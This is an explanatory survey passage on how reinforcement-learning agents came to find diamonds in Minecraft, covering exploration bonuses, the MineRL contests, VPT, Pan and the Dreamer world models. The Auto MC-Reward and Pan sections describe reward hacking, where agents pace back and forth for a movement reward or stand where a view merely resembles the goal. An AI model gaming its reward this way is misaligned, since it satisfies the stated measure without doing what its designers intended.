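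*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) reports the best results so far without domain knowledge on Montezuma's Revenge and two other hard Atari games. Its method runs a group of game copies, 32 in some experiments, and takes a few random actions in each. When the player dies in one copy, that copy restarts from the surviving copy with the highest score, and the RND error breaks ties. This search found high-scoring routes with about a tenth of the experience that agents trained on bonuses needed. It requires no hand-designed cells, but it still needs to restore saved states.

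### Shaped rewards and curricula in Minecraft

Reward shaping means adding rewards for intermediate steps, as in ObtainDiamond. Kanervisto and colleagues went further and rewarded the agent for every needed item it collected, until it had enough, with a separate policy for each item. This raised the average score only from 3.8 to 4.5. They gained far more when they also replaced the crafting policies with fixed scripts, so that the agent no longer had to handle this hard part of the control. The average rose to 33.5, and the best episode reached 547 points, enough for everything up to the iron pickaxe.

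A curriculum starts the agent on an easier version of the task, as Salimans and Chen did by starting near the end. This is easy to set up in Minecraft, because an agent can begin with tools it would normally have to make. *Auto MC-Reward* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) used such a start to isolate the last stage of the diamond task. The agent began deep underground with an iron pickaxe and had 60,000 steps to get within two blocks of visible diamond ore. It had already learned basic skills by imitating recorded play.

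The researchers had the language model GPT-4 write the reward function as a Python program. One copy wrote the code, another reviewed it, and a third read records of failed attempts and suggested changes. The program could give 1 point for success, subtract 1 for a disaster such as death, and add or subtract 0.1 as a hint.

The revisions show how easily a shaped reward goes wrong. The agent first earned the reward for movement by walking back and forth, so GPT-4 changed the program to reward visiting new places. The agent also kept dying in lava, so the next version penalised it for having lava in view. The agent then stared at the ceiling or the floor, so GPT-4 limited how far it could look up or down. After that, the agent learned to turn away from lava and keep searching.

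| Reward used in training | Found diamond ore | Escaped lava |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No further training after imitation | 38.9% | 46.8% |
| Success only (sparse) | 0.5% | 0% |
| Novelty bonus | 39.3% | 46.0% |
| GPT-4's reward, without review or failure analysis | 35.1% | 30.4% |
| With review | 40.5% | 40.7% |
| With failure analysis | 43.1% | 64.8% |
| With both | 45.2% | 70.0% |

Training on sparse reward destroyed nearly all the skills the agent had started with, and the agent often got stuck looking upwards. The reward GPT-4 wrote unaided also left the agent worse than before. Most of the gain came from analysing failures, which is also how a human designer would improve a reward. However, Li and colleagues trained for only 256,000 frames, or about three and a half hours of play. The comparison therefore shows which rewards help an agent learn quickly, and a sparse reward might do better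 with much longer training.

On the full diamond task in forest worlds, the method raised the success rate from 28.8 to 36.5 per cent. The agent received its position as numbers as well as the image, and the reward program read the distances to visible blocks from the game's data.

### Why new worlds are harder

In the same experiment, the novelty bonus improved the search for diamonds by only 0.4 percentage points, but it raised agents' success at reaching a tree on an open plain from 4.3 per cent with sparse reward to 45.8 per cent. This may be because a tree stands out on a plain, while stretches of tunnel look much alike.

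Montezuma's Revenge suits novelty bonuses because its rooms are few and fixed, and an unfamiliar room usually means progress. In their curiosity study, Burda and colleagues suggest that designers lay out games so that curious players advance. In Minecraft, novelty is much less closely tied to progress. An agent that walks across a plain keeps seeing new landscape, while a new pickaxe changes only a small part of the screen.

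Go-Explore has a different problem: the states and routes saved in its archive belong to one world. To train a policy that works in new worlds, it would need routes from many worlds, and it would have to group states into cells by useful differences rather than scenery. Intelligent Go-Explore, a 2025 variant, uses a large pretrained model to judge which differences are useful, but calling the model at every decision takes a lot of compute.

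Some recent results cast doubt on whether agents need novelty bonuses. In *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026), an agent without a bonus was competitive with RND on Craftax, a simpler game that combines Minecraft-like crafting with elements of NetHack. The agents received symbols rather than images, so the result is only weak evidence about pixel-based agents.

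*TopoExplore* (Carlson, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence on unfamiliar 3D places. It adds to Go-Explore a bonus for regions that the agent has walked around but never entered. The bonus left the score in Montezuma's Revenge unchanged because the game has few such regions, but the method found the goal in 167 of 189 two-dimensional test worlds, against 152 for Go-Explore. In simulated homes, a version of the explorer walked to its targets using only depth images, without restoring any states. A navigation policy trained on the recorded walks then succeeded 58 per cent more often in unfamiliar homes than one trained on shortest routes to the goal.

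Exploration in some places can therefore produce skills that work in others, even without saved states. But neither Carlson nor Mhammedi and Cohan tested their methods in Minecraft. Carlson's explorer also only had to find places, whereas an agent in ObtainDiamond has to make eight of the twelve rewarded items.

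## What did human demonstrations and videos add?

With exploration bonuses and shaped rewards, an agent must still discover for itself how to chop down a tree. An agent with recordings of people playing can copy the first steps instead. In the MineRL contests of 2019 to 2021, agents with such recordings and a small training budget typically got about as far as stone tools. VPT, an agent that Baker and colleagues introduced in 2022, got as far as the diamond pickaxe by combining online videos with far more reinforcement learning.

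### The MineRL contests

The organisers of the first MineRL competition, in 2019, wanted methods that learn from little experience, so they limited how much each agent could train. *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020) describes the rules. An agent could train on up to 8 million frames (about 110 hours) of its own play, for up to six days on a standard cloud machine. Entrants also received the MineRL recordings, over 60 million frames (about 830 hours) of human play. In the final round they submitted training code, which the organisers ran from random starting weights in a version of Minecraft with unfamiliar textures. Teams therefore couldn't use a network they had already trained on a bigger computer, or rely on a rule that depended on the colour of tree trunks.

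No agent obtained a diamond in 2019. The best team, CDS, averaged 61.61 points over 100 episodes, about 6 per cent of the average for recorded human games. An agent that gets as far as the furnace scores 67 points. In its best episode, the CDS agent reached what Milani and colleagues call "the penultimate prerequisite item", which, read literally, means the iron ingot. CDS used a form of deep Q-learning that learned from both human recordings and the agent's own play, and varied the proportion of human data during training.

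Of the top nine teams, the seven that used the recordings took the first seven places. The other two averaged about 8 points. The runner-up, mc_rl, scored 42.41 by learning from the recordings alone, without any practice in the game. But the teams differed in many other ways, and even with the recordings, the weakest of the seven scored only 14.73.

For the 2020 contest, the organisers cut training to four days on one graphics processor. Teams had spent much of their effort in 2019 simplifying the controls by hand, so the organisers also banned hand-picked actions and disguised the controls (Guss, Castro and colleagues, 2021, *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*). A neural network turned the commands and item counts into lists of 64 numbers, so entrants could no longer tell which numbers meant "craft". *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions* (Guss, Milani and colleagues,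 2021) reports a best average of 72.51 points, by a team called cit-ec.de. The next two teams scored 39.55 and 13.29.

In both years, first-round results did not predict second-round results well. The team that led the first round in 2019 was not in the top nine in the second, and cit-ec.de went from 6.40 points to 72.51. Teams could change their methods between rounds, and the organisers retrained the agents from scratch, so it is hard to say how much of the change was due to improvement rather than luck.

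### SEIHAI and the limits of a hierarchy

SEIHAI (Sample-efficient Hierarchical AI), by Mao and colleagues, was one of the leading entries in 2020. It is very probably the entry that the organisers list under the team name HelloWorld, with a score of 39.55. The researchers split the diamond task into a sequence of subtasks and trained a separate agent for each, using imitation or reinforcement learning. A scheduler chose which agent acted. Splitting the task this way shortens the wait for a reward, and researchers can cut the human recordings into examples for each subtask.

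If SEIHAI was the HelloWorld entry, it rarely reached iron tools. An episode that reaches the iron pickaxe scores at least 547 points, so with an average of 39.55, at most about 7 per cent of episodes could have reached it, even if all the others scored nothing.

The contest's limits may explain this. Eight million frames amount to only 444 full-length episodes. In ordinary play, the agent for a late subtask practises only when all the earlier agents have succeeded, so later agents get the least practice. Each also has to start from whatever situation the earlier agents leave, perhaps without the sticks or the crafting table that a person would have kept. Even if five agents in a row each succeeded 80 per cent of the time, the whole chain would succeed only 33 per cent of the time.

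In 2021 the organisers added an easier track that allowed any kind of solution, and Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues report that entrants on that track obtained a diamond. Tencent's JueWu-MC, another hierarchical agent, won the harder track with an average of about 77 points out of a possible 1,571. The best score under the stricter rules had been about 62 two years earlier.

### How VPT learned from unlabelled video

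The MineRL recordings include the players' commands, so an agent can copy them directly. Recordings like this are scarce. There is far more Minecraft video on the internet, but it shows only the screen. Baker and colleagues found a way to fill in the missing key presses and mouse movements, and trained their agent in six steps:

1. They hired players at $20 an hour and recorded the screen together with every key press and mouse movement. They used 1,962 hours of this play in the next step.
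2. They trained an *inverse dynamics model*, which looks at 128 consecutive frames (6.4 seconds) and estimates the player's action in each one. On recordings it had not trained on, it got 90.6 per cent of key presses right and explained 97 per cent of the variation in mouse movements.
3. They found about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video online and filtered out other game modes and pictures with logos or the player's face on them. This left about 70,000 hours, or eight years. The inverse dynamics model then labelled these videos with actions.
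4. They trained a policy with 0.5 billion parameters to copy the labelled actions. This took nine days on 720 graphics processors.
5. They trained the policy further on about 3,000 hours of video from the first minutes of new games.
6. They used reinforcement learning to teach it to make a diamond pickaxe.

The second step works because it is easier to infer what a player has just done than to predict what the player will do next. A prediction requires a guess about what the player wants. The inverse dynamics model estimates p(aₜ | o₁, …, o_T), where T is the last frame of the clip, so it uses later frames as well as earlier ones, while a policy has only the frames up to t. If later frames show cracks spreading across a block, for example, the player was holding down the attack button. Baker and colleagues found that the inverse dynamics model needed about a hundredth as much data as a policy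 trained to copy the same recordings. Their later tests suggest that 100 hours of paid play, costing about $2,000, would have been enough to train it.

The fourth step is *behavioural cloning*, which adjusts the policy's weights θ to make the labelled actions as probable as possible. It minimises

L(θ) = −Σₜ log π_θ(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ)

The cloned policy learned without reward to chop down trees, make planks, swim, hunt animals, and climb by jumping and placing blocks under itself. But it made only 0.19 crafting tables per hour, while the paid players made 5.44, and it got no further towards a diamond. After the fifth step, it made 2.5 times as many crafting tables but learned no new skills. When the researchers instead trained the policy further on 420 hours of paid players building houses, it also made wooden and stone tools.

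Training on more video helped. Policies made crafting tables only when they had trained on more than 5,000 hours, and made stone tools only after training on the full 70,000 hours and then on the house-building recordings. The effect of model size depended on the stage of training. The smallest of three models, with 71 million parameters, played best straight after cloning, but the largest played best after further training on house building. Comparing only the cloned policies would have led to the wrong conclusion about larger models.

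*Learning to play* (2025) applies a similar method beyond Minecraft, using an inverse dynamics model to train an agent on video from many games.

### Why copying fails over long tasks

Cloning doesn't train a policy specifically to look for diamonds, because many of the people it copies were doing something else. Even a policy that copied only diamond hunters would have difficulty finding diamonds, because its small errors would compound.

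Suppose the policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, as long as it is in a situation the recordings cover. After a mistake, it may find itself somewhere the recorded players never went, with no good example to copy. In the worst case, it then gets every remaining step wrong. The first mistake comes at step t with probability at most ε and spoils the remaining T − t + 1 steps, so

expected wrong steps ≤ ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

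If mistakes had no lasting effect, the expected number of wrong steps would be εT. Doubling the length of the task would then double that number, whereas it roughly quadruples the worst-case bound. For example, a ten-minute episode has 12,000 actions. With one mistake per 10,000 steps, the policy would get 1.2 steps wrong on average if mistakes did not compound, and about 5,000 in the worst case.

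Mistakes are easier to correct in real play, since a player who turns too far can turn back. But a cloned policy needs examples of recovery to learn this, and good players rarely make the mistakes that it makes.

An early version of VPT had a problem that may be of this kind. People press nothing in about 35 per cent of frames, for instance while they wait, but the cloned policy often did nothing in more than 95 per cent. A plausible explanation is that doing nothing leaves the picture almost unchanged, and in the recordings a still picture is often followed by more waiting, so one idle frame would lead to another. Removing idle frames from the training data generally made the policy craft more.

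### What reinforcement learning repaired

Reinforcement learning lets the agent practise in the situations its own mistakes lead to, and the reward gives it a goal. Baker and colleagues started from a smaller cloned policy with 248 million parameters and rewarded it for collecting the items needed for a diamond pickaxe. Over six days it played 16.8 billion frames in ten-minute episodes, although the main text of their paper gives roughly 14 billion. The larger figure equals 27 years of play and 2,100 times the experience allowed in the MineRL contests. If the player died, it dropped its items and returned near the starting point, and the episode continued.

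Practice can also destroy skills. The cloned policy had trained on videos of people smelting iron, but early in reinforcement learning it had no iron to smelt. While it got better at chopping wood, it could lose what it had learned about furnaces before that brought any reward. The researchers therefore added a penalty for drifting away from the cloned policy:

penalty = ρ × Σₐ π_clone(a) log(π_clone(a) / π_θ(a))

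The sum is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. It is zero when the two policies give every action the same probability, and it grows when the new policy gives little probability to actions that are likely under the cloned policy. The weight ρ started at 0.2 and shrank by 0.05 per cent after each of about 4,000 training rounds, to about 0.027. The agent therefore stayed close to human play at first and could move further from it later.

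The penalty also helps with exploration. Many algorithms encourage an agent to act more randomly until it learns which actions earn reward. With this penalty, the agent instead does what a human player would probably do, which is much more likely to lead to the next item.

The researchers also trained agents without some of these ingredients:

| Starting policy | Penalty for drifting | What the agent learned to obtain |
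| --- | --- | --- |
| Random weights | No | Occasional sticks, but no reliable supply of logs |
| Cloned from all the videos | Yes | Items up to iron ore and the furnace, but no iron ingots |
| Trained further on early-game videos | No | Logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |
| Trained further on early-game videos | Yes | Items up to the diamond pickaxe |

Agents that didn't start from human play earned almost no reward, even after this much training. The agent without the penalty stopped improving after about 100,000 episodes, with only the four items it could already obtain before reinforcement learning. The researchers had tried five learning rates for this agent, so a poor choice of learning rate probably doesn't explain the result. They ran each full experiment only once, but these differences are probably too large to be due to chance.

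The complete method gave the following success rates:

| Item obtained within ten minutes | VPT agent | Paid players |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Iron pickaxe | Over 80% | 57% |
| Diamond | Almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

Baker and colleagues give exact figures only for these three items. But making an iron pickaxe normally requires all ten earlier items on the ObtainDiamond list, so the agent's success rate for each of them was probably also at least 80 per cent.

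On this evidence, the researchers call the agent human-level at making iron pickaxes and mining diamonds. The comparison probably favours the agent. The players had 20 minutes to make a diamond pickaxe, but the table includes only what they obtained in the first ten. The agent had trained specifically for ten-minute episodes. The researchers also describe the players as proficient, though they advertised the job as requiring no Minecraft experience.

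The agent was much weaker at the last stage, getting from the first diamond to the pickaxe, which requires three. When the players had found a diamond within ten minutes, they had also made the pickaxe in about four cases out of five, compared with only about one in eight for the agent.

### Pan and goals given as images

VPT's cloned policy also had no way to take instructions. Baker and colleagues tried training it on the commentary from about 17,000 hours of video. When they gave it the sentence "I'm going to explore", it travelled farther than usual, but they describe this kind of control as weak.

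In July 2026 the robotics company Pantograph presented Pan, a 4-billion-parameter Minecraft model that receives its goal as an image. Alex, a Pantograph founder, said on the forum Hacker News that Pan had trained on about 500,000 hours of Minecraft video. That is about seven times as much as VPT's filtered collection.

Pantograph's *A General Goal-Conditioned Minecraft Model* (2026) explains how the model learns from videos that contain neither rewards nor actions. To replace the rewards, training uses a later frame of a video as the goal for the earlier part, a technique called *hindsight relabelling*. For example, if a player wanders around and then builds a stone wall, the frame showing the finished wall becomes the goal, and the earlier frames become an example of how to reach it. Nobody has to write a reward function, and even a video of a failed attempt is useful because it shows how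 to reach the result the player did get.

From these examples the model learns a *value function*, which is roughly

V(o, g) ≈ P(the player later reaches goal image g, given the current image o)

The model can also learn to predict the next frame on the way to a goal. It learns to control the game only at the end, from a smaller set of recordings with known key presses and mouse movements. VPT, by contrast, had to label all its videos with actions before it could copy them. Pantograph argues that a good value function makes acting much easier, because the agent only has to choose a next step that improves its chances.

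This could also reduce compounding errors. After a mistake, a value function can still estimate which next step would bring the agent closer to its goal, even if no player in the videos made that mistake. But the estimates are also learned from human videos, so they may be unreliable after such unfamiliar mistakes, when the agent needs them most.

Pantograph tested Pan on goals the model had not specifically trained for, including walking to a village, extending a cobblestone wall, laying a wooden floor, and harvesting and replanting crops. The company reports that Pan can also fight monsters, search for particular objects and get through obstacle courses. Some of its results concern *reward hacking*, in which an agent satisfies the stated goal without doing what its designers intended. Goal images make this a risk because an agent asked to build a wall might instead find an existing one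 and stand where the view looks similar.

These tests are better evidence of the range of things Pan can do than of how reliably it does them. Alex says the team built the test environments after training, while "trying to find interesting things it can do". Tests chosen this way are likely to favour the model's strengths. He also calls the model "a lot less consistent" than the conventional AI in games. At launch, the company was still considering whether to offer public access, so outsiders could not yet easily run their own tests.

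Tests on short goals in prepared scenes are also weak evidence of whether Pan could complete the long route from bare hands to a diamond. To compare Pan with VPT, testers would have to start Pan with an empty inventory in a few hundred new worlds, give it ten minutes in each, and count the diamonds. A single picture of a diamond might not guide Pan well enough, because at the start of a game the diamond is thousands of actions away and the estimated chance of reaching it would hardly change from one step to the next. A person could supply pictures of the intermediate items, but would then be supplying part of the plan.

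## How do world models learn to find diamonds?

A *world model* is a neural network that predicts what will happen next in a game from the agent's observations and action. An agent can practise inside these predictions, which reduces or removes the need for the enormous amount of real play that VPT used to find diamonds. Two agents from Google DeepMind have found Minecraft diamonds this way. DreamerV3 (2023) used no human recordings, and Dreamer 4 (2025) learned from recordings alone, without playing the game during training. Both find a diamond in fewer than one episode in a hundred.

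### How DreamerV3 trains

DreamerV3 first appeared in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, and the journal *Nature* published the final version, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues' *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (2025). Training repeats five steps:

1. **Encode.** An encoder turns the current image and any other inputs, oₜ, into a compact code zₜ. A recurrent network keeps a running summary hₜ of earlier codes and actions. Together they form the state sₜ.
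2. **Predict.** The world model learns to guess the code zₜ from hₜ alone, before it receives the new image. From the full state it also learns to predict the reward and whether the episode continues, and to reconstruct the image.
3. **Imagine.** Starting from stored experience, a policy network called the *actor* picks an action, the world model predicts the next state and reward, and the actor picks again, for 15 steps. This takes place entirely in codes, so the model doesn't have to draw any images.
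4. **Improve.** A second network, the *critic*, learns to estimate the return from each imagined state. The actor learns to favour actions that turn out better than the critic expected.
5. **Act.** The actor plays the real game, without looking ahead, and the new experience goes into the store. For every new step of play, the networks train on 32 stored ones.

The world model minimises the sum of three losses at each step:

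L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 × L_rep

L_pred = −ln p(oₜ | sₜ) − ln p(rₜ | sₜ) − ln p(cₜ | sₜ)

L_dyn = L_rep = max(1, KL[q(zₜ | hₜ, oₜ) ‖ p(zₜ | hₜ)])

Here c is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends, q is the encoder's distribution over codes given the image, and p is the model's prediction of that distribution without the image. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which VPT also used. L_dyn and L_rep have the same value, but L_dyn trains the model to predict the codes better, while L_rep trains the encoder to make them easier to predict. L_rep has only a tenth of the weight, because an encoder could make its codes perfectly predictable by leaving out all the useful information. The floor of 1 switches both terms off once the prediction is good enough, and training then concentrates on L_pred.

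Reconstructing the image gives the network something to learn from in every frame, even though the actor never uses the reconstruction. The reward for a new item, by contrast, comes at most twelve times in an episode. When the researchers removed the learning signals one at a time on a set of 14 tasks, performance depended mostly on reconstruction and much less on predicting rewards and values.

Fifteen steps of Minecraft last only three quarters of a second, so the agent never imagines a whole trip to a diamond. The critic has to account for everything later. It trains on estimated returns that mix the imagined rewards with its own estimates v:

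Rₜ = rₜ + γ cₜ [(1 − λ) vₜ₊₁ + λ Rₜ₊₁]

with λ = 0.95, and the critic's estimate stands in for the return at the last imagined step. The discount factor γ is 0.997, so a reward 1,000 steps away counts for only 5 per cent of its value, against 37 per cent with VPT's setting. The agent therefore depends heavily on the intermediate rewards for planks, pickaxes and so on.

### How one setting serves many tasks

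Hafner and colleagues used the same settings on more than 150 tasks, from Atari games to simulated robots. This is difficult because rewards may be 0.01 in one task and 10,000 in another, and a learning rate that suits one will usually fail on the other. They handle large numbers with a function that squeezes them:

symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1)

The symlog function turns 1 into 0.69 and 1,000 into 6.9, and leaves numbers near zero almost unchanged. The critic also predicts probabilities over a range of possible returns rather than a single average. In Minecraft the return can depend on whether the agent finds iron, and the average would not match the return in either case.

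The actor needs a further adjustment, because it must balance reward against exploration. It maximises

Σₜ [(Rₜ − vₜ) / max(1, S)] × ln π(aₜ | sₜ) + η × H(π)

where H is the *entropy*, a measure of how random the policy is, η is 0.0003, and S is the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns. Dividing by S keeps large rewards from drowning out exploration. The minimum of 1 protects against the opposite problem. Suppose an agent has found nothing yet, and its returns vary only between −0.01 and 0.01 because it gains and loses a little health. Dividing by the gap of 0.02 would magnify these differences fiftyfold, and the agent would settle on some habit before it had seen a single log.

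### A diamond in every run

The Minecraft task gave the agent 1 point for the first of each of the twelve items on the ObtainDiamond list, and added or subtracted 0.01 as it regained or lost health. An episode ended after 30 minutes or when the agent died. Each run lasted 100 million steps, which is 58 days of play at 20 steps a second. With 64 copies of the game running at once, this took about nine days on one graphics processor. (Danijar Hafner's figure of around nine days of continuous play to find a diamond, in Scientific American's *This AI Speedrunner Taught Itself to Play Minecraft*, matches this computing time much better than the agent's playing time.)

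In the 2024 revision of *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, the agent found at least one diamond in all ten runs. The researchers also trained three standard algorithms that have no world model, tuning them for this task. Some of these agents made iron pickaxes, but none found a diamond.

| Algorithm | Average points per episode, out of about 12 | Runs that found a diamond |
| --- | --- | --- |
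| DreamerV3 | 9.1 | All |
| IMPALA | 7.1 | None |
| Rainbow | 6.3 | None |
| PPO | 5.1 | None |

Finding a diamond in every run is weak evidence that an agent can find them reliably, because each run includes so many episodes. By the end of training, DreamerV3 obtained a diamond in 0.4 per cent of episodes, or one in 250. A run contains about 2,800 episodes if they all last the full half hour, and more if the agent dies early. Even an average success rate of one in a thousand would give a run of 2,800 episodes a 94 per cent chance of at least one diamond.

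The original 2023 version of *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* reported less success. Only 24 of 40 runs obtained the full score, which includes a diamond, and they did so in 50 episodes altogether, or at most one episode in 2,200. The earliest success came after 29 million steps and the median after 74 million. The later version trained twice as much on stored experience and changed several parts of the algorithm, so the improvement has no single known cause.

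### What DreamerV3 received besides the image

DreamerV3 received a 64-by-64-pixel image of the game along with other information. *Minecraft Diamond Env*, the software for the task published on PyPI, lists how many of each of 391 kinds of item the agent holds, the highest count of each so far in the episode, the item in hand, and the agent's health, hunger and breath. The agent can use the highest counts to tell which rewards it has already collected, even after it has used up the items.

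The controls were simpler than a human player's too. The agent chose one of 25 commands, and a single command could craft a pickaxe or smelt iron. Minecraft has 379 crafting recipes, but the commands covered only the seven that lead to a diamond, so the agent could not waste wood on a door or a boat. The software also held the jump key down for 200 milliseconds after each press and kept the agent from looking straight up or down.

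Faster block breaking probably helped the most. The 2023 version set the speed to 100 times normal, following earlier work at OpenAI, and the 2024 revision also used that work's setting. According to MineDojo's documentation, even 10 times normal speed lets an agent break a log with one hit instead of four or five. At 100 times, a log that normally takes a player three seconds to break takes less than one frame, so even a random agent can break it with a single press.

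The other three algorithms had the same aids, so their comparison with DreamerV3 is fair. The aids matter for comparisons with VPT, which had to hold the attack button and drag items through menus. They also qualify the researchers' description of DreamerV3 as working "out of the box", because the researchers adapted the game to the algorithm. The description does fit the algorithm itself, whose settings they did not adjust for Minecraft, and Hafner told Scientific American that the diamond test was an afterthought.

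### How Dreamer 4 practises without the game

DreamerV3 corrects its world model by playing. If the model wrongly predicts that a furnace will appear, the agent tries to build one, fails, and adds the failure to its training data. A robot may not be able to learn this way, because a half-trained policy can break things. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) therefore made Dreamer 4 learn only from a fixed collection of recorded play, which is harder. They used 2,541 hours of recordings by players Baker and colleagues had hired, which included key presses, mouse movements and a log of events such as items crafted.

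Dreamer 4 takes images of 640 by 360 pixels as input and acts through a keyboard and mouse. Its world model has two parts. The first, the *tokenizer*, compresses each frame from about 690,000 colour values to 8,192 numbers and learns to rebuild the frame from them. During training, up to 90 per cent of the image is hidden, which the researchers found makes the generated video more consistent.

The *dynamics model* predicts the compressed version of the next frame from up to 192 earlier frames and the player's actions. It works like an AI image generator, which starts with random noise and removes it in stages. In training, the researchers mix a real compressed frame z with noise:

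z̃ = (1 − τ) × noise + τ × z

where τ runs from 0 (only noise) to 1 (the clean frame). The network learns to recover z, and its squared error has the weight 0.9τ + 0.1, because a frame that is nearly all noise teaches it little.

Removing noise in 64 small stages gives good images but only 0.8 frames a second on one graphics processor, which is too slow for millions of practice sequences. Using four large stages instead made the video far worse. The researchers therefore also trained the network to produce in one large stage the same result as two stages half the size, which restored nearly all the quality with four stages. After further changes, the model generated better video than the slow version and ran at 21 frames a second, slightly faster than Minecraft.

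Training the agent takes three phases:

1. The tokenizer and then the dynamics model learn from the recordings.
2. The same network learns to copy the players' actions and to predict when they complete one of 20 tasks, such as "mine iron ore" or "craft planks". It receives the name of the task as an additional input.
3. The policy practises inside the world model. Each sequence starts from a moment in the recordings and continues with actions chosen by the policy and frames generated by the model. The reward predictor from the second phase judges whether the policy has completed its task.

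The third phase minimises

½ × (average of ln π(a | s) where the outcome was worse than expected) − ½ × (average of ln π(a | s) where it was at least as good as expected) + 0.3 × KL[π ‖ π_clone]

This makes good actions more likely and bad ones less likely, regardless of how good or bad they were, so a rare, valuable task counts no more than a common one. The last term keeps the policy close to the one that copied human players, as a similar penalty did in VPT. It also limits the risk that the policy strays far from human behaviour and learns to exploit the model's mistakes, which no real play corrects.

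To check the accuracy of Dreamer 4's world model, the researchers had a person play inside it and try 16 tasks, such as building a wall, riding a boat or using a furnace. The person completed 14, compared with 5 in the large version of Oasis, an earlier Minecraft world model, partly because Oasis would generate whole structures after the player had placed a few blocks. But Dreamer 4's model has a memory of only 9.6 seconds, and items in its inventory sometimes change for no reason.

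Dreamer 4 has two billion parameters, and the researchers trained their models on 256 to 1,024 of Google's TPU v5p chips. DreamerV3 has 200 million parameters and needed a single graphics processor. Dreamer 4 needs less play in the real game but far more computing power.

### How often Dreamer 4 reached each item

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap ran 1,000 episodes of 60 minutes, each in a random world and with an empty inventory. They compared Dreamer 4 with four policies that only copied recorded play:

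- **VPT** is the version trained on online videos and then on early-game videos, before reinforcement learning.
- **Cloning from scratch** is a new network trained on the paid players' recordings.
- **Cloning from Gemma 3** starts with a vision-language model that Google had already trained on images and text.
- **Cloning from the world model** is Dreamer 4 after its second phase, before any imagined practice.

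| Item | VPT | From scratch | From Gemma 3 | From the world model | Dreamer 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log | 84.3% | 97.3% | 98.5% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Planks | 65.3% | 95.7% | 98.3% | 99.6% | 98.9% |
| Stick | 52.6% | 95.0% | 97.7% | 98.9% | 98.7% |
| Crafting table | 4.7% | 93.5% | 97.2% | 99.1% | 98.5% |
| Wooden pickaxe | 0.0% | 86.5% | 94.1% | 97.3% | 96.6% |
| Cobblestone | 6.9% | 83.9% | 91.6% | 97.2% | 95.9% |
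| Stone pickaxe | 0.0% | 53.8% | 76.7% | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Iron ore | 0.1% | 26.5% | 46.3% | 62.9% | 66.7% |
| Furnace | 0.0% | 16.2% | 42.4% | 51.1% | 58.1% |
| Iron ingot | 0.1% | 4.3% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 39.5% |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.0% | 0.6% | 11.2% | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| Diamond | None | None | None | None | 0.7% |

The researchers point out that Dreamer 4 did much better than VPT with about a hundredth of the data. However, VPT may have played worse in this test than in Baker and colleagues' own. Their measurements imply that this policy makes roughly one crafting table every two hours, which is hard to reconcile with the VPT column, where it makes one in only 4.7 per cent of hour-long episodes. The column also leaves out the VPT agent that practised in the real game. That agent found diamonds in almost 20 per cent of ten-minute episodes and is still far better at finding them than Dreamer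 4.

### What imagined practice added

The last two columns of the table show the effect of imagined practice. It made no difference to the early items, which the cloned policy already obtained nearly every time, but it raised the success rate for the iron pickaxe from 16.9 to 29 per cent. It also cut the average time to an iron pickaxe in successful episodes from 17 minutes to just over 13.

The evidence on diamonds is weaker because the agent found one in only seven of 1,000 episodes (0.7 per cent). The true rate could plausibly be between 0.3 and 1.4 per cent. Still, if practice had made no difference, the chance that all seven diamonds came from the agent that had practised would be one in 128.

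In the same experiment, being given task names improved the policy's results much more than practice did. During the test, Dreamer 4 follows a list of 25 instructions written by the researchers rather than choosing its own tasks. The list starts with ten logs and twenty planks and ends with mining diamonds. The cloned policy's success rate for the iron pickaxe was 16.9 per cent when it was trained with task names and 0.1 per cent when it was trained without them.

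The list also has the agent make a new crafting table before each of the three pickaxes, which avoids the problem of having left the table on the surface. Each instruction specifies a number of items, so something has to count them before the agent can move on. The counts presumably come from the game, in which case the policy uses only the image but the complete system also uses game data.

The list helps little with the last instruction. Only about one in 41 of the episodes in which Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe ended with a diamond, compared with about one in four for the VPT agent, which had real practice. Dreamer 4 had about 45 minutes left on average, so it did not simply run out of time. Its short memory is a likely reason, because it remembers less than ten seconds and cannot tell which tunnels it has already searched. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap suggest future work on long-term memory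 and on small amounts of corrective play in the real game.

One of their experiments covers the parts of Minecraft beyond the diamond. They trained a world model on video from the whole game but gave it the players' key presses and mouse movements only for the Overworld, where players start. In the Nether and the End, where it had no action data, its predictions of what an action would do still gained 76 to 80 per cent of the accuracy that a full set of actions provides. A future agent might therefore learn much about the End, where the dragon lives, from ordinary online video. However, the model was only predicting the next 16 frames, and winning a fight there would require much more.

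### Three claims about finding diamonds

"AI can find diamonds" may mean that an agent has found one, that it finds them reliably, or that it can find them without ever having played. DreamerV3 showed that an agent could find a diamond without human recordings, and Dreamer 4 showed that an agent could find diamonds without ever having played. Neither agent finds them reliably, and their success rates are weak evidence of which is better because almost every test condition differs between the two.

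| Condition | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Image | 64 by 64 pixels | 640 by 360 pixels |
| Other input | Inventory, item in hand, health, hunger, breath | Current task, from a list written by people |
| Controls | 25 commands, with one-step crafting | Keyboard and mouse |
| Block breaking | Greatly sped up | As in VPT's tests |
| Human recordings | None | 2,541 hours |
| Practice in the game | About 1,400 hours | None |
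| Episode | 30 minutes or until death | 60 minutes |
| Episodes with a diamond | 0.4% | 0.7% |

At these rates, DreamerV3 would need up to 125 hours of play per successful episode and Dreamer 4 about 143. The VPT agent needed less than an hour.

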